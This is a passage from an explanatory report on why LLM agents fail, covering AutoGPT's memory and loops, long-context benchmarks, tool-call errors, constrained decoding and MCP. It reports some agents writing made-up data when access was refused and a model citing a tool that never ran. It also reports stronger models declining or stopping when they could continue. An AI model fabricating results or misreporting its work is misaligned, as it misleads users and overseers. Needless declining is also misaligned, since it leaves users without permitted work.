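AutoGPT's answer to the limited window was to keep a copy of each step outside it. After every command, the harness saved a piece of text containing the model's reply, the result and any feedback from the user. A separate model converted this text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts about similar things get similar vectors. A common measure of how close two vectors a and b are is the cosine of the angle between them:

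similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. A vector database is a program that stores many vectors and quickly finds the ones closest to a given vector.

Before each call, AutoGPT's harness joined the last nine messages into one text, looked up the ten most similar entries in the store, and put them in the prompt as events from the agent's past. If the entries didn't fit in the space for instructions and memories, the harness removed them one at a time until they did. With 1,000 tokens of instructions and entries of 500 tokens each, only three of the ten would have remained.

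This method finds old text on the same subject, but an agent about to open a page needs to determine whether it has already opened that page. Suppose the laptop agent from the earlier example opened review page B and found that every machine on it cost more than 800 dollars. Twenty steps later, this result is no longer in the prompt, and the agent is looking for more reviews. The store contains a plan to open page A, the result from page B, and several remarks about the need for more reviews of cheap laptops. These entries have similar vectors because they are all about the same subject. The result from page B is the only one that could keep the agent from opening that page again, but it has no special priority. If ten other entries are slightly closer to the recent messages, the harness doesn't retrieve it.

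A plain list of opened pages would have shown whether the agent had already opened a page. AutoGPT's memory entries had no field for whether an action had succeeded or which step it belonged to. Mem0, a company that sells memory software for agents, describes a similar problem with facts about users. A query may match a note about a user's hometown more closely than one about their technical background, even when the agent needs the latter.

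The code also suggests how an agent could keep repeating itself. The harness saved each step as soon as it finished, so the entries most similar to the last nine messages were often those same messages, already in the prompt. If the agent had just made the same search three times, the retrieved memories were likely to be about that search too. The prompt then contained many examples of one action and few of any other, and a model trained to continue text tends to continue such a pattern.

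It is less certain how much of AutoGPT's looping came from its memory. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, blamed the "finite context window" in April 2023. Xiao, who cited reports of agents still stuck after running all night, thought instead that AutoGPT had too few commands and that GPT-4 was too weak at breaking a problem into parts those commands could handle. ReAct sometimes repeated the same thought and action within runs short enough to fit in the window, which gives some support to Xiao's view. Forgetting explains why an agent would return to a page it had opened long before, but not why it would repeat an action still visible a few lines above.

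AgentGPT, a similar agent that ran in a web browser, had the same problem. AgentGPT's *Memory* warns that agents "tend to forget their prior actions" after a few rounds, and recommends a vector database as the solution. AgentGPT's *v.0.7.0-beta*, a set of release notes, describes a more sensible use for the database: filtering out repetitive tasks. Comparing a proposed task with earlier ones checks more directly whether the agent has already done it. The filter can still mistake a new task for a repeat, because checking the price of one laptop and checking the price of another are nearly identical as text.

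### Why AutoGPT dropped its vector databases

AutoGPT removed support for outside vector databases in version 0.4.0. Weaviate, which makes one of these databases, added a notice dated 5 June 2023 to its AutoGPT guide, saying that the removal was temporary and directing users to version 0.3.1. Xiao had called the databases overkill in April 2023, but the removal does not necessarily mean that retrieval had failed.

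According to AutoGPT's *Releases*, the developers removed support for Pinecone, Milvus and Weaviate because they were rewriting the memory system and the changes had made the connections to these databases incompatible. They kept a version that stored memories in a local file and called the removal a "stop-gap measure" that would speed up development. The same notes describe the rewrite as a foundation for better retrieval. Documentation from the time of version 0.4.7 still listed the databases as removed, and by then the command for loading a user's own files into memory had also stopped working.

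Xiao's criticism concerned whether AutoGPT needed a specialized database, not whether similarity search found the right memories. He calculated that AutoGPT's high costs would keep its store below about 10,000 entries. A computer could compare a query with all of those in less than a second, while a call to GPT-4 took about ten seconds, so a specialized database saved almost no time.

When AutoGPT's developers released version 0.3.0, they named prompt generation and the memory system as the source of most remaining problems. They had also built a memory test with ten levels, and AutoGPT could pass only the first four.

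### Larger windows and long histories

A larger context window lets an agent keep more information in its prompt, but the model can still fail to use it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, accepts about a million tokens, more than a hundred times as many as the GPT-4 that AutoGPT used.

*Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson Liu and colleagues, was an early demonstration that a model's accuracy can depend on where information appears in its input. They gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The models generally did best when it was near the beginning or end, and worse when it was in the middle. In the worst case, GPT-3.5 answered less accurately than it did with no documents.

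Acting on its own history is harder for an agent than finding a sentence in a stack of documents. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this harder skill on real websites in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*. They divided each of 56 tasks into two parts, the second of which the agent could understand only if it remembered the first. For example, an agent might first look for hotels near a particular airport and later have to find restaurants near "that airport". They inserted records of unrelated tasks between the two parts until the history reached a chosen length, from 25,000 to 150,000 tokens. They counted a run as a success only if the agent passed every required checkpoint, with an average of 4.5 per task.

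With no unrelated history, GPT-4.1 completed 44.4 percent of the tasks and o4-mini completed 46.2 percent. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 fell to 2.7 percent, even though about six-sevenths of its context window was empty. O4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, fell only to 21.2 percent. Chung and colleagues summarize the results as a drop from 40–50 percent to less than 10 percent, but that describes the worst cases, not every model.

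GPT-4.1's runs failed most often by getting stuck in a loop. Over all the lengths tested, 44 percent of its runs ended at the step limit with the agent repeating itself, as did 43 percent of o4-mini's and 17 percent of those by Anthropic's Claude 3.7. Agents usually stayed in a loop even when the prompt told them to recognize it and try something else. Other agents carried on with the unrelated task they had seen most recently. One that should have been looking for a park map of Six Flags in Mexico might continue searching for restaurants on Yelp. Another agent went back to the right cruise company's site but searched for cruises in general, having lost the detail that the route was from Miami to the Bahamas.

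The experiment changed more than the length of the history, however. When Chung and colleagues inserted unrelated tasks, they also placed the agent on the website where the last of those tasks had ended, so it had to work out that it was in the wrong place. This extra step could account for part of the initial drop. They also found no clear trend in the types of error as the history grew longer, so the loops can't be purely a result of length. The four models date from the first half of 2025, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to agents at the end of 2026.

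Later work has found the same general pattern. *AgentLongBench* (2026) tested agents on long records of their interactions with an environment and found that accuracy fell sharply as the records grew and involved more tool use. At the same total length, models did worse when the answer was buried in dense tool output, so length alone did not explain the fall. Models also had trouble keeping track of a state that changed over many steps, though they could often fall back on general knowledge when the wording gave them a clue. Systems that retrieved old material for the model did not reliably solve these problems.

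*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes similar behavior in programming agents. As conversations got longer, the agents reread files, repeated tool calls that had already failed, and wrote redundant summaries that took up more of the context window. The review attributes the failures of Chung's web agents to losing track of the goal "rather than to outright retrieval failure", but the original results don't clearly separate the two. In 72 percent of GPT-4.1's runs, the agent never got back to the right website, which Chung and colleagues counted as a retrieval failure.

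### Paging, summaries and notes

Since a model does worse with a cluttered prompt, most fixes involve choosing what goes into it. One of the first was MemGPT, which Charles Packer and colleagues introduced in October 2023. It is based on paging, the process by which an operating system moves data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large, slow disk. MemGPT divides the context window into fixed instructions, a short block of notes that the model can edit, and a queue of recent messages. When the queue is nearly full, the harness adds a warning to the prompt so that the model can save anything important. If the queue overflows, the harness replaces the oldest messages with a summary and keeps the full text in a searchable store outside the window.

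In MemGPT, the model uses tool calls to edit its notes and search the store. AutoGPT's harness ran the same kind of search before every model call, using the last nine messages as the query. A MemGPT agent can instead search for a page's name when it is about to open that page. This makes retrieval more precise, but the model has to suspect that there is something to look up. An agent that has completely forgotten a failed attempt may have no reason to search for it.

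A simpler method is to keep a running summary of earlier events. AutoGPT 0.3.0 updated one after each step, and version 0.4.1 included a fix for crashes that the summarizing had caused. A summary keeps the prompt short, but the model has to write it before anyone knows which details will matter. If it reduces the visit to page B to "read several reviews", the agent can still open page B again, because the summary doesn't show which pages it has read. Chung and colleagues tried a variation in which the model summarized the history at every step with its current task in mind, and the summary was added to the prompt after the full history. Three of the four models improved modestly at 150,000 tokens.

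Another method is to summarize one subtask at a time. In Context-Folding, which Albayaydh and colleagues describe, an agent opens a separate branch for a subtask, such as finding the cause of a bug. It does all the searching and reading there, then returns to the main history with a short summary of the outcome. Its developers also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful runs, to teach the model when to open a branch and what to bring back. The model therefore learns to manage its memory as part of the task, whereas AutoGPT relied on a prompt instruction to save important information to files.

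Notes in files are probably the closest thing to the explicit records of the older planners. For the laptop task, an agent could maintain a file like this:

```text
Goal:    three laptops under $800, saved in laptops.csv
Found:   Alder 14, $649; Birch 15, $729
Opened:  review page A (two suitable)
         review page B (all above $800)
Failed:  shop page C (needs a login)
Next:    open another review page
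```

The harness can put the whole file into every prompt, which adds perhaps a hundred tokens. The model can then read directly that page B is a dead end. The file also survives when the session ends, and the user can read and correct it. AutoGPT could have kept such a file with its "write_to_file" command, but nothing in its harness required the model to do so or to read the file later. Newer agents, such as OpenClaw with its memory files, do this routinely. The model can still write a false entry, which can mislead it in every later session.

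*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests whether memory can give a web agent the kind of knowledge an experienced colleague has. Its 451 questions about particular online environments cover facts that stay the same or change over time, procedures, local pitfalls, and whether a request rests on a false assumption. The answers are in the records of up to 500 earlier tasks, which contain as many as 115 million tokens. This is more than a hundred times the size of a million-token context window, so each memory system has to search the records and pass on a small amount of evidence.

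The best results came from systems that used a coding agent to work through the records, but these were slow. *Agentic AI's Selectivity, Memory and Systemic Limits* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a report written by the AI model Claude, gives the top score in the original paper as 72.5 percent, compared with 48.5 percent for the best system based on ordinary similarity search. Even the top-scoring system got more than a quarter of the answers wrong.

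Hwang, Xuan and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use*, compared different ways of storing the same experience. A tool graph records which tool followed which in successful runs and uses this to suggest the next one. Written insights describe what to do and what to avoid in a given kind of situation. Hwang and colleagues tested both on nine open-weight models and two benchmarks, making 18 combinations. The better of the two tool-graph systems, H-EPM, produced a statistically significant improvement in four combinations and needed more than twice as many model calls. Written insights produced a significant improvement in nine, with almost no extra calls, but made results significantly worse in one.

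One example is a task that depends on the date of a holiday. The tool graph never suggested searching for the holiday first, but a written insight led the agent to look up the date before continuing. However, some of the apparent benefit of memory did not come from the memories. On one Mistral model, H-EPM raised the score from 0.545 to 0.603 out of 1, and the score was still 0.602 with all its suggestions removed. The gain came mainly from making more tool calls, since the agent scored 0.594 without any memory when it was told to try the available tools before giving up. A test of a memory system therefore needs a comparison in which the agent does the same amount of extra work without the memories.

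### Does an autonomous agent have to learn on the job?

All these repairs leave the model's weights unchanged. Some critics think this is the deeper problem and that no amount of note-taking will solve it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a well-known version of the argument in *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025). It can be set out in five premises:

1. Many jobs depend on knowledge specific to one workplace, such as which reports a client always sends back. Neither the model's training data nor its instructions contain this knowledge.
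2. People acquire much of it by doing the work and learning from their mistakes.
3. A model with fixed weights doesn't learn by doing the work, so it has the same abilities on the hundredth day as on the first.
4. Somebody therefore has to keep supplying what is missing or correcting the same mistakes.
5. An agent that needs such help isn't autonomous, because autonomy means finishing the task without a person's help.

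An agent built on a fixed model therefore can't do these jobs autonomously. It could still do some tasks alone without learning anything. For example, finding three laptops takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of a workplace.

The first premise is well supported for longer jobs. According to Hetzscholdt, leading models answered at most about 14 percent of the questions in LongMemEval-V2 when they had no access to the earlier records. General training evidently doesn't supply the knowledge these questions require.

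The usual reply to the step from the third premise to the fourth is that the agent also includes its harness and notes, which can change every day even though the model stays the same. If an agent writes down that a client rejects reports without a summary page, it can include one the next morning without being reminded. On this view, training already gives the model the general ability, and it lacks only local facts and rules. MYCIN's success is evidence that written rules can work well in a narrow field, and a language model can write its own notes instead of depending on specialists. Notes are also easier to correct than weights, because a person can read a bad note and delete it.

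Patel objects that some skills can't be passed on in writing. He compares relying on written notes to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom makes one attempt and leaves. The next student gets only written instructions based on the last one's mistakes. No instructions would be good enough for a beginner to play well on the first try. How serious this is depends on the job. Playing an instrument is an extreme case, and much office work already relies on manuals, checklists and handover notes. But judging whether a draft will satisfy a particular editor may be closer to playing the saxophone.

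A variation of the reply relies on long contexts instead of notes. An agent that kept everything it had seen in its context window could learn from its actual attempts rather than a summary. The records in LongMemEval-V2 are already far too long for this, and the web agents that Chung and colleagues tested did badly with much shorter histories. The agent would still need a good way to select what is relevant, which is the problem that notes and retrieval are supposed to solve.

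Supplying the right information may not be enough either. In one version of their experiment, Hwang and colleagues had the memory always suggest the correct next tool, but the Mistral model's score rose to only 0.682. Agents still gave up without calling the tool, called it too early, or used the wrong arguments. Written insights combined with the instruction to keep trying reached 0.671, so better guidance can make up for some of these failures without changing the weights.

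The argument therefore shows that an agent in a long job must retain and apply what it learns, but not that the learning must happen in its weights. Whether notes are enough depends on the job. LongMemEval-V2 tests this only in part, because answering a question about past work is easier than using the answer unprompted during a new task. A more direct test would give an agent the same job for several months, with and without its notes, and count how often a person had to correct a mistake the agent had made before.

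## Tool calls that break

An agent can remember everything it needs and still fail at a single tool call, as some of Hwang and colleagues' agents did. These failures occur at different points in the call and need different fixes.

A tool call has six stages. The model decides whether it needs a tool, chooses one, fills in the arguments and writes the call in the required format. Other software then executes the call, and the model reads the result.

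### One request, six ways to fail

Suppose it is Monday, 7 December 2026, and a user writes: "Put a half-hour call with Marta in my calendar for Friday at three." The agent has three tools, called find_events, create_event and create_reminder. The right call is:

```json
{
  "name": "create_event",
  "arguments": {
    "title": "Call with Marta",
    "start": "2026-12-11T15:00",
    "minutes": 30
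  }
}
```

| Stage | How the request can fail there |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to call | The model replies that the call is in the calendar, but never used a tool |
| Choosing the tool | The model picks create_reminder, or invents a tool named schedule_meeting |
| Filling in the arguments | The model enters 4 December, the Friday that has just passed |
| Formatting the call | The model writes "half an hour" where the calendar needs a whole number, or leaves out the last brace |
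| Executing the call | The calendar service is down, or it saves the event but its confirmation never arrives |
| Reading the result | The service marks the event as tentative because of a clash, and the model tells the user it is confirmed |

Ordinary software can catch some of these errors. A parser rejects JSON with a missing brace, and the harness can check whether schedule_meeting exists. But a well-formed event wrongly set for 4 December passes both checks, and the user may not notice until Marta fails to call. Since 2023, developers have made much more progress on the errors that software can detect than on the others.

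### Why calls broke so often in 2023

LangChain's early harness had to extract each tool call from ordinary text. If the model wrote "Action: I should check the calendar first", the harness got a sentence instead of a tool name. A stray quotation mark could make AutoGPT's JSON unreadable. In both cases the model learned the format only from the prompt. Models sometimes began with a friendly opening such as "Here is the command", even when the prompt forbade it, because that is a likely way to start a reply.

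Invented tool names have a similar cause. A model may call schedule_meeting because that is a plausible name for a calendar tool, even if it isn't on the list of available tools.

Outside services also changed. If a calendar service renamed the field "minutes" to "duration", a call that had worked the day before would fail, even though the model and the harness were the same. A programmer would read the new documentation, but an agent with the old description in its prompt would probably make the same call again.

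OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 produced the required structure less than 40 percent of the time on the company's test of complex JSON formats. AutoGPT used a simpler format but started out with an even earlier GPT-4, which had no special training in tool calls, so this figure isn't an estimate of AutoGPT's error rate. Developers coped by adjusting their prompts, writing repair software and resending requests until the reply was usable.

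In *ToolScan*, Kokane, Zhu and colleagues (2024) sorted tool-call errors into seven types. The model can make too few calls, repeat the same call, invent a tool's name, invent an argument's name, give an argument the wrong type, give it the wrong value, or format the call incorrectly. They tested 13 models on 150 requests about subjects such as films, patents and spaceflight, for which people had marked the acceptable sequences of calls. Before running a call, the test harness checked its format, names and types, and reported any mistakes to the model.

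The best model, a GPT-4 version from January 2024, completed 73 percent of the requests. It made no format errors and never repeated a call. Its most common mistake was making too few calls. When asked for details of the film *Endgame* and the streaming services showing it in the United States, GPT-4 looked up the film but not the streaming services. Smaller models had more basic problems. Vicuna-13B, a model built for chat, completed 16 percent of the requests, and about half of its calls contained invented tool names.

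When the harness checked a call and reported the problem, models could usually correct a wrong name or type on the next attempt. Without that feedback, they often repeated the same wrong name. This part of the repair therefore required better checking software but not a better model.

### Function calling

On 13 June 2023, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with extra training to recognize when a request needs a function and to reply with JSON that fits the function's definition. The developer describes each function in a separate part of the request. If a user asks about the weather in Boston, for example, the model can return a call to get_current_weather with a location and a temperature unit.

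The call arrives in its own field, so the harness doesn't have to search for it in text. Willison saw the feature as the ReAct pattern with models trained to carry it out. The agent loop was the same, but the model had now been trained on the format.

Training makes valid tool calls likely but does not guarantee them. Willison (2024) recalled in a blog note, *OpenAI*, that function calls usually had the right structure but could still be invalid JSON. By August 2024, training had raised GPT-4o's score on OpenAI's test of complex formats to 93 percent. At that rate, an agent making 50 equally complex calls would produce three or four broken ones.

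### Constrained decoding guarantees the form

OpenAI closed the remaining gap with constrained decoding, a method that open-source developers had already used. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Constrained decoding sets this probability to zero for any token that would break the schema, which is the formal description of the fields a call may contain and the type of each one. If V is the set of tokens that are still allowed, the new probability of a token t is

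p′(t) = p(t) / (sum of p(u) over all u in V) if t is in V, and 0 otherwise.

Take a schema for the calendar in which "minutes" must be a whole number:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {"minutes": {"type": "integer"}},
  "required": ["minutes"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The model has written `{"minutes":` and must now choose the next token. Suppose only four tokens have any real chance:

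| Next token | Probability before | Allowed by the schema | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "half | 0.50 | No | 0 |
| thirty | 0.10 | No | 0 |
| 30 | 0.30 | Yes | 0.75 |
| 60 | 0.10 | Yes | 0.25 |

The two allowed tokens had a combined probability of 0.40, so the software divides each token's probability by 0.40. It repeats this after every token because the allowed set keeps changing. For example, an opening brace is valid at the start of the call but not in the middle of the word "minutes". To track which tokens are allowed, OpenAI's software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what can follow what.

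With both training and constrained decoding, GPT-4o scored 100 percent on the same test. The guarantee doesn't hold if the model refuses an unsafe request or the reply reaches its length limit before the last brace. When OpenAI introduced the feature, the guarantee also didn't cover several calls made at once.

The example also shows why a valid call can be wrong. Both forbidden tokens began a correct answer written in words, and removing them raised the chance of a 60-minute event from 0.10 to 0.25. The schema doesn't specify how long the user wants to talk, so it can't favor 30 over 60. Training has to do that, which is one reason to combine the two methods.

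A schema can rule out more errors if it lists the permitted values. If it lists the three calendar tools, the model cannot call a tool that isn't among them, such as schedule_meeting. But a schema can also lead the model to make up a value. If the calendar requires a guest's email address and the user hasn't given one, the model must put some text in that field, and a made-up address is valid text. Developers can avoid this by allowing an empty value. In one of OpenAI's examples, which extracts tasks from meeting notes, the due date may be "null" when nobody mentioned one.

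### The Model Context Protocol

With function calling, developers still had to connect each agent to each service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, gives agents and services a common way to describe and call tools. A service runs a program called a server, which sends the harness a list of tools on request. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its arguments. The harness passes the list to the model and sends any resulting calls back to the server in a standard form.

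Without a shared standard, linking 10 kinds of agent to 40 services would take up to 400 separate connections. With MCP, each agent and each service supports the protocol once, for a total of 50 implementations. MCP also helps when services change, because the harness can fetch the current description instead of relying on an old copy in its code. ChatGPT plugins had a similar description file, but it worked within OpenAI's own product.

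MCP doesn't ensure that a description is clear or that a call makes sense. Its error handling is also basic. A server can mark a result as an error, and the harness is supposed to pass this on to the model. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) cites an audit in which MCP servers flagged 18 of 21 deliberately caused failures, but none of the flags gave the cause or a remedy.

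### Inventing a missing detail

A user who asks for "a call with Marta on Friday" has left out the time. The agent could ask the user, or check whether the calendar has only one free slot. It could also guess 10:00, and the harness would accept the tool call.

In *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) studied how often people leave such gaps. They had ten volunteers each write one request per service for 100 web services, then examined the 1,000 requests. Of the faulty requests, 56.0 percent lacked a necessary detail, 17.3 percent contained a mistake, 15.3 percent asked for something the tools couldn't do, and 11.3 percent were ambiguous. For example, a question about the director of *The Matrix* is ambiguous if several films have that title.

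They then built NoisyToolBench by introducing these four kinds of fault into 200 clear requests. A program played the user and answered if the model asked the right question. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, GPT-4o asked the right question for 52 percent of the requests with a missing detail and for only 12 percent of those with a mistake. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini never asked the right question in any of the four groups.

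Wang and colleagues blame the training objective. A model that has learned to continue text tends to fill a gap with something plausible. This probably explains the default behavior, but the models could also ask. When a prompt told them to check first whether the request was complete, the rate at which they asked about missing details rose to 90 percent for GPT-4o and 78 percent for o3-mini. The share of correct final answers for these requests rose from 16 to 52 percent for o3-mini, but only from 34 to 36 percent for GPT-4o.

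More recent models still have trouble with incomplete requests. In *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 234 tasks in seven versions each, one clear and six that each had a different kind of problem found in real conversations. GPT-5.4 completed 44.0 percent of the clear versions but 24.8 percent of those with missing details. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 44.9 to 28.6 percent. Missing details caused a larger average drop among the leading commercial models than any of the other five problems, which included contradictory instructions and an angry tone.

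Scores are low even for clear requests, partly because a run counted as a success only if the agent made all the necessary calls in a permitted order and left every record in the right state. More surprisingly, the stronger models often stopped too soon, asking the user for details or declining to continue when they could have worked out the answer from the conversation or by using a tool. NoisyToolBench mostly showed the opposite mistake, with models guessing when they should have asked.

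A prompt that simply encourages questions can therefore correct one fault and worsen the other. The agent has to distinguish details it can look up, such as Marta's address in the contact list, from those only the user knows, such as the preferred time. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) still describes language-model agents' ability to notice missing information and ask for it as underdeveloped.

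### Single calls and longer conversations

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard is a widely used comparison of how well models call tools. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) set out to create a standard test because it is hard to judge whether a call is valid and hard to collect varied, realistic functions. For many tasks, the grading software compares the call's structure with acceptable answers instead of running the function.

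The fourth version gives 40 percent of the overall score to web search and memory tasks, 30 percent to conversations over several turns, and 10 percent each to two sets of single-turn calls and to recognizing when no available function is relevant. LLM Reference's *BFCL* reproduces the official results as updated on 12 April 2026, and gives a top score of 77.5 percent. These are the results for five well-known models, rounded to whole percentages:

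| Model | Overall | Single-turn calls | Several turns | Web search | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 72 | 88 | 68 | 78 | 56 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 70 | 88 | 59 | 83 | 54 |
| o3 | 63 | 82 | 62 | 51 | 52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56 | 82 | 28 | 76 | 46 |
| Qwen3-235B | 52 | 90 | 45 | 51 | 19 |

The single-turn column covers the first of the two sets, where all five models score above 80 percent. Qwen3-235B has the best single-turn score but the worst overall score, because the longer tasks require it to keep track of earlier results as well as produce valid calls.

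The overall pattern in these results is more informative than the ranking. Nanbeige4-3B, a model with three billion parameters, scores 51 percent on multi-turn conversations, compared with 28 percent for GPT-5.2. It is unlikely to be the better agent in general, so the scores probably depend a good deal on how well a model suits the test's setup. The results include no models released since April 2026.

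Special calling modes don't always help models make the right number of calls. Albayaydh and colleagues report that, in the leaderboard's tasks with multiple functions, models using such a mode averaged about 77.5 errors in the number of calls, compared with 21 for models working from ordinary prompts. A format can guarantee that each call is readable, but the model must still determine how many calls the request needs.

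*ToolFailBench* (Soni, July 2026) tests whether models call a tool when they should and then use what it returns. It has 1,000 single-turn tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a value that differs from what the model is likely to remember. For example, the tool might return a share price of 212 dollars when older texts suggest 180, so an answer of 180 would show that the model hadn't used the result. The other 250 tasks offer the same tools but don't require them.

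Soni tested 19 models, and Grok 4.3 had the highest rate of clean tool use, at 86.33 percent. It failed to make a valid call in 11.80 percent of the tasks that needed one, ignored the result in 1.74 percent and added invented data in 0.13 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini had clean-use rates of about 79 percent, and most of their failures were also missing calls. Soni counted calls that didn't execute as missing, so the missing-call figures can include some formatting problems.

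The opposite error, calling a tool without needing it, was rare in 17 of the 19 models, occurring in at most 1.61 percent of the control tasks. The exceptions were two Llama 3.1 models from 2024. The larger one, with 70 billion parameters, made unnecessary calls in 77.73 percent of these tasks, while the similarly sized Qwen2.5-72B made none. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the difference, and Soni suggests that the models' training does.

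A smaller model, GLM-4-9B, made no working tool calls, yet some of its answers began by naming a tool as the source and then gave plausible figures. A user who saw only the answer would have had no reason to doubt it, but anyone who checked the harness's log would have seen at once that no tool had run.

Soni didn't test the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so 86.33 percent isn't a limit on what agents could do in December 2026. The tasks were also too short to show whether a model would still use a result correctly after 20 more calls.

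### After an error message

Even a perfect call can fail because the service is unavailable. The agent then has to work out the right response, which depends on the error. If the service is temporarily down, the agent can try again. If an argument is empty, the agent should correct it. If the agent doesn't have permission, it should stop and tell the user.

Woo and colleagues studied whether the way an error message reaches the model affects this choice. In November 2026, they reported tests on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the first experiment, they created 60 scenarios, each with a temporary, a correctable and a permanent error. They varied where the message appeared and whether it came with a sentence of advice.

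An error normally appears as the result of the tool call. When a temporary error appeared there, five of the six models in the main experiment repeated the call in at most 37 percent of cases, even though repeating it was the right action. When Woo and colleagues instead removed the failed call from the history and described the error in a note in the user's message, the same five models almost always responded correctly to temporary and correctable errors.

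But this arrangement caused the sixth model, Llama-3.1-8B, to keep making calls after permanent errors. Adding the instruction "Do not call any tool again" didn't stop it in any of 60 cases, while putting a new user message after the failed call stopped it in 59 of 60. A second experiment found the same weakness in the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. That model stopped correctly in 95 percent of cases with the normal arrangement, in 2 percent when the failed call was missing from the history, and in 100 percent when the history was intact and the note came in a new message.

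Woo and colleagues built this last arrangement into the harness, the software that runs the model. On ToolMaze, a set of tasks with deliberately faulty tools, it raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on another set of longer tasks. It was also poor at recognizing errors, and gave the right advice for only 29.8 percent of them on ToolMaze. A harness that was given the type of each error did better still.

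The clearest practical example was a coding agent that had to fetch data from a service and save it. When the service refused access, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the new software. Without the software, it wrote a file of made-up data in a third of the runs with one model and half of those with the other, which is much worse than reporting the failure. These rates are rough because there were only six tasks for each model.

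Other tests have found that agents retry too often rather than too rarely. According to *CRITICTOOL* (2025), many models got stuck repeating a call when an unstable tool returned errors, and few skipped the step or ended the task. Both results can be true, because an agent that doesn't distinguish a briefly interrupted call from one that can't succeed can give up on the first and keep retrying the second. Woo and colleagues also cite an experiment on very small models in which leaving a failed call in the history raised the chance of repeating it from 6 to 54 percent. AutoGPT's loops may have had a similar cause.

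Retrying can do damage as well. If the calendar saves the event but the confirmation gets lost, a second attempt creates a duplicate call with Marta. For a payment, the same mistake charges the customer twice. The agent could first use find_events to check whether the event exists. It is more reliable for the harness to attach a unique number to the request, so that the service can detect and ignore repeats. LangChain and other companies now offer ready-made software for handling tool errors, but Woo and colleagues found no controlled tests of it when they surveyed the field in October 2026.

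### Hundreds of tools

AutoGPT had 20 commands, while an agent connected to several MCP servers can have hundreds of tools. The first difficulty is that tool descriptions take up space in the model's context, since the harness normally has to include them in every call. If each description takes 200 tokens, 20 tools need 4,000 tokens and 500 tools need 100,000.

The second difficulty is confusion between similar tools. The patent tools in ToolScan included get_patent_with_title and get_patent_with_title_and_date, and models sometimes chose a similar tool that ignored part of the request. Kokane and colleagues measured the similarity of two names as the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in both:

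J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Kokane and colleagues removed the words common to all the patent tools' names before comparing them. This left "patent title" and "patent title date", for example, which share two of three words and so have a similarity of 2/3. Models did worse with groups of tools whose names were more similar. However, the test used only ten requests from each group, and the groups also differed in other ways, so it doesn't prove that the names were responsible. Albayaydh and colleagues report the same general tendency from larger tests with thousands of web services, in which failures increased with the number and variety of tools.

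Tool search is the usual remedy. The harness keeps most descriptions outside the prompt and gives the model a tool for searching them. For the calendar request, the model might search for "add calendar event". The harness returns the three closest descriptions, which take 600 tokens instead of 100,000, and the model calls one of them. Gorilla, a 2023 research system that predates MCP, retrieved documentation for a model before the model wrote a call.

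Searching for tools saves context space, but it helps less with choosing between them because it tends to return similar tools. For example, create_event and create_reminder may well appear together. If the search misses the right tool, the model may use a poor substitute or treat the task as impossible. The model is also unlikely to search for a suitable tool if it doesn't recognize that one could exist.

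Finding tools on the open web is even harder. *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents basic tools, such as a browser and a way to run code, and let them look for anything else they needed. One task was to forecast China's economic output, which required the agent to discover the World Bank's online data service and use it with its own code. GPT-5 averaged about 46 percent across the whole test, but only 57 of the 437 tasks required the agent to discover a tool, so this score mostly reflects other skills.

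### Which stages are largely solved

Formatting is the stage of a tool call closest to being solved. Constrained decoding ensures that a finished call has the required structure, and it can eliminate invented tool names as well as invalid JSON. Current models also choose reliably among a few clearly different tools, and the better ones rarely ignore a result they have just received. Failures of these kinds were common in the agents of 2023.

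Deciding whether to call a tool is only partly solved. Most recent models avoid needless calls, but in July 2026 even the best model in Soni's test missed about one necessary call in eight. Some calls will always fail because services go down and change. Good harness software can limit the harm, but models differ widely in how they respond to the same error.

The arguments remain the hardest part of a tool call to check. Software can confirm that 4 December is a date, but it can't detect that the user meant a different Friday. The simplest protection is to show the user the full date before saving the event. This works well for one appointment, but an agent that needs approval for every call can't finish a task on its own.

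A series of tool calls can also fail even when each call is valid. Yang and colleagues examined the failures of four models and found that the most common was using tools in the wrong order, such as changing a record before looking it up.

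## Shallow planning

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions by working out in advance what each would change and whether together they would reach the goal. It is supposed to prevent errors such as changing a record before looking it up, where the tool calls are valid but their order is bad. The agents of 2023 mostly did two easier things that people also called planning.

### Search, plan-like text and the next step

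Planning proper is a search through the states that actions would produce. STRIPS did this before its robot moved.

Writing text that looks like a plan requires only knowing what plans usually contain. "Book the venue, send the invitations, order the cake" sounds like a sensible wedding plan even if nobody has checked that the venue is free on the date in the invitations.

An agent that chooses only its next step does little planning. It picks an action that seems useful in the current situation, without working out where that action would lead.

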